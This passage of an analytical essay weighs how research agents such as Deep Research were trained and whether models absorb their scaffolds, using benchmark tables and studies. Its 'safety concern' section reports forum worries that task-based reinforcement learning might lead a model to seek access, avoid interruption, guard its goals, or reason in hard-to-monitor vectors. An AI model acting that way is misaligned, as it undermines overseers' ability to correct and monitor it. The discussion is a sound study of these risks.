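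OffSeeker scored 26.6% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, against 25.5% for WebSailor-32B, an agent four times its size that had online training. WebExplorer, an agent of OffSeeker's own size with online training, beat it on three of six benchmarks and lost on the other three. Zhou and colleagues also list two other agents, WebSailor-v2 and DeepDive, before and after online reinforcement learning. With DR Tulu added, the effect of a second training stage looks like this:

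| Agent | Benchmark | After imitation | After second stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-v2, 30B | BrowseComp | 24.4 | 35.3 | Online reinforcement learning |
| DeepDive, 9B | BrowseComp | 5.6 | 6.3 | Online reinforcement learning |
| OffSeeker, 8B | BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | Preference optimisation |
| DR Tulu, 8B | Four report benchmarks | 53.9 | 63.7 | Online reinforcement learning |

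Online reinforcement learning helped two of these agents a lot but did almost nothing for DeepDive. The paper's title is fair if it means that a team can build a decent search agent without the online stage, but the stage is not useless.

The stronger argument for imitation is that reinforcement learning is expensive and slow. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning lasted 25 days. The comparison somewhat favors OffSeeker, because its search cost of zero excludes the searches that produced its training examples.

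### Which design choices matter

These uneven results suggest that training details matter. Wan and colleagues tested some of these details by changing one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter agent. The average score across ten benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 71.07% after four changes.

They first replaced the word-overlap reward with a judgement from a cheap language model. Word overlap can badly misjudge answers. If the reference answer is "12 March 1978", the wrong answer "12 March 1987" matches two words out of three, while "NYC" gets no credit for "New York City". They then replaced GRPO with RLOO, a similar method that always learns from attempts by the current version of the model, whereas their GRPO setup used attempts from slightly older versions. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation and its adjustment for length made no clear difference, so the exact advantages in the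 worked example may matter less than using attempts from the current model. Third, they added harder questions to the data, removed faulty ones and selected questions by difficulty.

The last change was to the scaffold. When the agent made a malformed tool call, the code repaired it or returned an error message instead of ending the attempt. This raised the average from 69.86% to 71.07% without further training.

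The team tested only one model, on questions with short answers, for at most 320 training steps. Their finding about length also fits poorly with the trouble Nguyen and colleagues had, although the two adjustments differ and the Salesforce agents could make far longer searches. A choice that helps in one setup may not help in another, and OpenAI's setup is unknown.

### Why these results cannot confirm OpenAI's recipe

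The experiments make OpenAI's account believable. Reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded the final answer or report improved search in models from several developers. Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained with both imitation and online reinforcement learning, came fairly close to Deep Research on the hard searches in BrowseComp. Zhou and colleagues list it at 43.4%, compared with 51.5% for Deep Research. Small models remain far behind. The best agent from Wan and colleagues scored 6.2% on a sample of the same test.

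A circumstantial argument also supports OpenAI's claim. When OpenAI was building Deep Research, it had few good sources of browsing examples for a model to imitate. It could have used people, as it did for WebGPT, or its own prompted demo. If it wanted a model that browsed much better than either, it had good reason to let the model learn from its own attempts.

Outsiders cannot infer an agent's training method from its scores or habits. OffSeeker and WebExplorer reached similar results with different training methods, and a model that imitates a careful searcher will also plan and backtrack. The open experiments leave unclear whether OpenAI needed a supervised warm start. Zheng and colleagues did not use one, but Shao and colleagues got worse results without one than with just 5% of their examples. OpenAI started from an early o3, which was much stronger than either team's starting model,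 so it may have needed a smaller warm start or none. Even if an outside group followed every detail OpenAI has made public and matched Deep Research's scores, it could still have used a different algorithm, different tasks and a different grader.

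## Whether models are absorbing agent scaffolding

Within weeks of the launch, people were citing Deep Research as a sign that models were absorbing their scaffolds, or learning behaviour that developers used to supply in code and prompts. That argument combines three theses, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The product thesis:** Deep Research learned its control flow, such as which search to run next and when to stop.
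- **The training thesis:** training a model on a kind of task generally works better than writing a workflow for it.
- **The obsolescence thesis:** scaffolds will become unnecessary.

OpenAI's account supports the product thesis, which concerns a single system. The training thesis needs comparisons across many tasks, and DeepResearcher's gains during training support it only for search. Even if the training thesis is true, the obsolescence thesis wouldn't follow, because agents might still need code to run their tools, store their notes and enforce permissions.

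### Doria's case for the model as the product

Alexander Doria, who trains models at Pleias, argued in the essay *The Model is the Product* (March 2025) that model makers would displace many of the companies that build applications on their models. Doria thought that general scaling was giving poor returns for its cost, while reinforcement learning on chosen tasks was working better than expected. Doria also thought the price of running models was falling so fast that their makers could not sustain their businesses by selling tokens and would have to sell finished products. Doria's main examples were Deep Research and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

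Doria described the technical change as "displacing complexity", meaning that training handles the awkward cases so the deployed system can be simpler. At Pleias, Doria hoped to replace a chain of brittle retrieval steps, including query expansion and result reranking, with two trained models.

Doria says Deep Research could search "without any external calls, prompts or orchestration". He is wrong about the calls. His next lines quote OpenAI's system card, which lists searching, clicking and scrolling, all of which act on something outside the model. Developers who use the research model directly must connect at least one data source. They can cap the number of calls, and OpenAI returns a log of the model's calls to search, open a page or find text within it. Doria also overlooks the other models that questioned the user and prepared the request when he says there were no prompts. His claim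 that there was no orchestration is closer to the truth if orchestration means a fixed order of searches, but then he is restating the product thesis without adding evidence for it.

Doria's other comparisons are also weak. Doria contrasted Deep Research with similar products from Google and Perplexity by quoting Hanchung Lee, who assumed that those companies had done little fine-tuning because they had published nothing about it. Doria also pointed out that Devin and other coding workflows had scored much higher with Claude 3.7. Those gains show that the model mattered, but also that a better model can make an existing workflow more useful.

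As commercial evidence, Doria noted that OpenAI did not sell Deep Research through an API, which would let developers build it into their own software. Doria also quoted Naveen Rao of Databricks, who predicted that closed model makers would stop selling API access within two to three years. But OpenAI began selling access less than four months after the essay. The version name on OpenAI's *o3 deep research* page gives the date as 26 June 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, developers get the same research models as ChatGPT, and the larger one costs $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

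According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI shut that model down on 23 July 2026 and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, as the substitute. This fits the earlier finding that the general-purpose o3 roughly matched Deep Research. Browsing seems to have become an ordinary skill of general models, which supports the idea that models are absorbing agent scaffolding, but not Doria's view that the product is a separate research model.

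### Removing structure as models improve

In July 2025, Lance Martin, who built an open-source research agent, described the same shift from his experience as a developer. The agent's first version, from late 2024, was a workflow in which one model call split the request into report sections, several workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the code joined the results. Martin did not let the model call tools because it did so unreliably at the time.

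Models soon got better at calling tools, but Martin's workflow couldn't take advantage of this. It also split every request into sections, even when that was a poor way to research the question, and the reports were sometimes disjointed. Martin then built several agents that could plan their own research. But each agent still wrote its own section, so the reports remained disjointed until Martin moved all the writing to a single final step.

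The resulting agent scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a test of research agents. This put it in the top ten and, in Martin's view, close to agents trained with reinforcement learning. Martin gave no score for the original workflow, so the gain from removing structure is unknown. The account supports Tobin's criticism of hand-built graphs, but it is weak evidence for the training thesis, because Martin did no training and benefited from other companies' better models. It also doesn't support the obsolescence thesis, because the final version still had several agents and a separate writing step, both of which Martin chose.

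Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, describe this shift across the whole field. They distinguish two kinds of agent with a pair of formulas:

pipeline-based: a = f(π_θ)  model-native: π_agent ≡ π_θ

Here π_θ is the model's rule for choosing its next output, f is the external code or prompt that constrains it, and a is the resulting action. A model-native agent chooses its actions by π_θ alone.

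The survey repeats the product thesis without testing it. Its introduction calls OpenAI's system the first model-native deep research agent and credits the approach with more consistent long searches and deeper discovery, but the survey reports no experiment that separates the effect of the training from that of the stronger model. It also leaves OpenAI's system out of its comparison table of research agents.

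The table also shows that the strict definition is hard to meet. It lists 14 model-native research agents and marks five as multi-agent systems, including DeepResearcher, which has a separate browsing agent.

Sang and colleagues give a general reason to expect training to replace scaffolding. Text on the web contains many questions and answers but few records of the steps between them, and paying people to write those steps is expensive. Reinforcement learning lets a model produce the steps itself. The argument is sensible, but a strong teacher model can also supply the steps, as the imitation experiments showed.

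They expect scaffolds, the code around a model, to shift from compensating for missing abilities to providing services such as identity checks, shared memory and monitoring. They think frameworks such as LangChain will remain important during a transition from 2025 to 2027, with more autonomous agents after that.

### The safety concern

In an online discussion in February 2025, one writer feared that end-to-end reinforcement learning on tasks could give a model instrumental goals, which it adopts because they help it achieve other goals. For instance, a model rewarded only for finishing tasks might learn to seek more access or avoid interruption, because both help with many tasks.

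The writer also asked how much of Deep Research's improvement came from this training and how much from a better prompting scheme, in which the model asks the user for clarification, searches, thinks about the results, and then decides what to search for next. If prompting accounted for most of the improvement, developers could get similar agents without taking the extra risk. Another participant proposed testing this directly by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold that searched in several rounds, then wrote an outline and each section in turn. They offered a $250 bounty for a working version.

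A different commenter was unhappy about the training but had largely expected it, so saw little reason to become more pessimistic. This commenter named two observations that would matter:

- whether the incentives in end-to-end training produce goal guarding, where a model acts to protect its goals from being changed, or other dangerous traits;
- whether models become harder to monitor and interpret if they start to think in "neuralese", internal vectors instead of readable words.

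Finding neither problem would be only modestly good news, because web research doesn't seem to require the full range of agency.

Deep Research still reasoned in text, so it was not an example of neuralese. The question about prompting remains open because the ablation is missing. The safety concern depends on the product thesis and on how much the training contributed, but not on the obsolescence thesis, since a model could acquire unwanted goals as easily in a large scaffold as in a small one.

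### Turning written advice into learned behaviour

The most direct later evidence of absorption comes from *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with written "skills", short cards of advice on how to do a task. They then removed the cards and tested whether the model still behaved as advised.

For each training task, the model first makes four attempts without help. It then reads those attempts, along with their outcomes, and writes four candidate skills. Testing every skill with new attempts would be slow and unreliable, so the system estimates its value from the attempts it already has. For a skill s, a task x and an attempt τ in which the model wrote T tokens, it calculates

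d(s, τ) = (1/T) · [log p(τ | x, s) − log p(τ | x)]

This is positive if adding the skill to the prompt makes the model more likely to produce that attempt. When some attempts succeeded and some failed, the skill's estimated value is

U(s) = ½ · (average d over successes) − ½ · (average d over failures)

Suppose a skill raises d by 0.04 for the successes and lowers it by 0.02 for the failures. Its value is then 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The system adds the best skill to the prompt for four more attempts, but only if its value is positive. The model then trains on all eight attempts through GRPO.

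In one household task, the model had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. Its early attempts left out the cleaning. A skill included the instruction to clean the soap first, and a later version of the model cleaned it without the skill.

To measure this effect more widely, Zhong and colleagues picked training tasks on which skills had helped at an early stage. They retested those tasks later with no skills in the prompt:

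| Benchmark | Setting | Gain in unaided success (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Simulated online shop | 19.7 | 0.0 to 39.5 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in text | 29.6 | 20.4 to 38.9 |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated experiments | 65.0 | 56.0 to 73.5 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 16.6 | 10.7 to 22.5 |

The WebShop interval reaches zero, so that gain is uncertain. The other three gains are clearly positive, but they overstate how much the skills contributed. The model had trained on these tasks and would probably have improved on them with ordinary reinforcement learning too. Selecting tasks where skills had helped also favours those where the model had been unlucky without them, and its scores on those tasks would rise somewhat on a retest even without skills.

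An ablation on separate test tasks gives a better estimate. The full method scored 94.8% on ALFWorld and 45.1% on WebShop. When the model learned to write skills but never used them in its attempts, it scored 90.3% and 41.5%, so practising with the skills added about four points on each test.

Models don't always absorb the scaffolding they train with. Evolving-RL, another method that trains with written skills, scored 41.8% on WebShop with its skills and 27.7% without them, so its agent had apparently come to rely on the skill text.

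Zhong and colleagues also found that, on average, skills helped when the model solved a task in only a minority of four unaided attempts and did harm when it solved most or all of them. These measurements fit Martin's experience that useful structure can become a hindrance as models improve. The study supports the training thesis for written advice, but offers little support for the obsolescence thesis, because the trained agent still needed code to run its loop and pass its actions to the environment.

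### How much scaffolds still matter

If scaffolds were becoming unnecessary, the choice of scaffold should make less difference over time. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured that difference in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), using Princeton's agent leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, on benchmarks including GAIA.

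They began with a regression that predicts accuracy from cost and benchmark:

log[A / (1 − A)] = α + β · log(cost) + benchmark effect

A is the share of tasks an agent solves. The transformation on the left gives more weight to gains near 0% or 100%, where each point is usually harder to achieve. This regression explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of terms. Gundlach and colleagues then added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms improved the fit more, so scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did.

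In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so that saving equals roughly two years of progress. But the effect depends on the model. On GAIA, moving from Princeton's general scaffold to Hugging Face's research scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, however, a specialised scaffold helped every model compared.

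The ranking of scaffolds above models applies only to this sample. Most of the scaffolds appear on just one benchmark, where the main comparison is with a single general scaffold, and some may be overfitted to that benchmark. The models were all fairly recent and came from leading laboratories. Including much weaker ones would probably have made the choice of model matter more. The data also cannot show whether scaffolds matter less than they used to.

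*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, has some evidence on that trend. On a benchmark of software tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The gap fell from 20 points to 4.4, only partly because the newer models' scores were closer to 100%. The odds of success with the best scaffold were about 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, and 1.3 times for the newer ones. The comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of Opus and covers fewer scaffolds for them, but it supports a weak version of the obsolescence thesis, that better models depend less on the choice of scaffold.

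Models still depend on scaffolding to some extent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that control procedures designed for ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, still improved results with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI recommended as a substitute for its research model. But a higher average score can be misleading. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes scaffolds that researchers had optimised for better scores but that left an agent less able to solve harder problems.

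Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so. They suggest that a company could train a model inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, as Anthropic might do with Claude and its coding tool, Claude Code. Claude performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark in their data, but the data cannot establish why. Doria had earlier noticed that Claude 3.7 worked well in Claude Code while the rival editor Cursor struggled with it. If fitting the model and scaffold to each other explains this, Doria could be right that model makers will capture most of the value even if the obsolescence thesis is false, because they would also own the best scaffolds.

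### A limit on what a model can absorb

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ask whether a model can always learn to do what its scaffold does. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can be capable of every step of a computation and still be unable to carry out the whole computation.

The example is finding a route through a network of one-way links. Each point could stand for a state of partial reasoning, and each link for a valid next step. The model only has to check whether one given point links to another, which is a simple lookup. The scaffold runs a breadth-first search. It starts at one point, queries the model to find which others it can reach in one step, records them, and repeats this from each new point. For a network of N points, it needs at most N² queries and memory proportional to N.

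A "student" model that has absorbed the scaffold would have to look at the whole network and decide by itself whether a route exists. The proof that some students cannot do this has three steps:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. These circuits have a fixed depth however large the input is, although they can grow wider.
2. A short chain of thought does not help. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input size n, the number of possible chains is bounded by a power of n, and a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel.
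3. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve with very little memory. If a shallow circuit could solve it, shallow circuits could solve everything in NL.

Complexity theorists widely believe the last possibility is false. If they are right, no student of this kind can find routes correctly in every network.

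The result rests on a conjecture, requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the problems grow, and concerns success on all inputs, so a student could still do well on typical ones. The theorem also severely limits the student's reasoning. For a network of 1,000 points, which has a million possible links, it allows a fixed multiple of about 20 tokens (the base-2 logarithm of a million), whereas Deep Research reasons for many minutes.

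Experiments by Gai and colleagues show a similar pattern in practice. They ran Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that called the model 85 times for each competition mathematics problem, producing 64 solutions and merging them in stages. With the scaffold, the model solved 43.6% of the problems. A student of the same size, trained to reproduce the whole process in one pass, levelled off near 36%, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In smaller experiments, same-size students caught up when the scaffold was simpler or when they could reason for longer. The students learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning might have narrowed some of the gaps, but it could not overcome the limit in the theorem, which applies to any training method.

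This weakens the strongest form of the obsolescence thesis, that a model can absorb any scaffold without getting larger or thinking for longer. It doesn't count against the product thesis, because Deep Research can reason at length, call tools repeatedly and run Python, so it isn't one of the student models the theorem covers. It could solve the route-finding problem by writing and running a breadth-first search program. The strategy would then come from the model, but the scaffold would still have to provide the interpreter.
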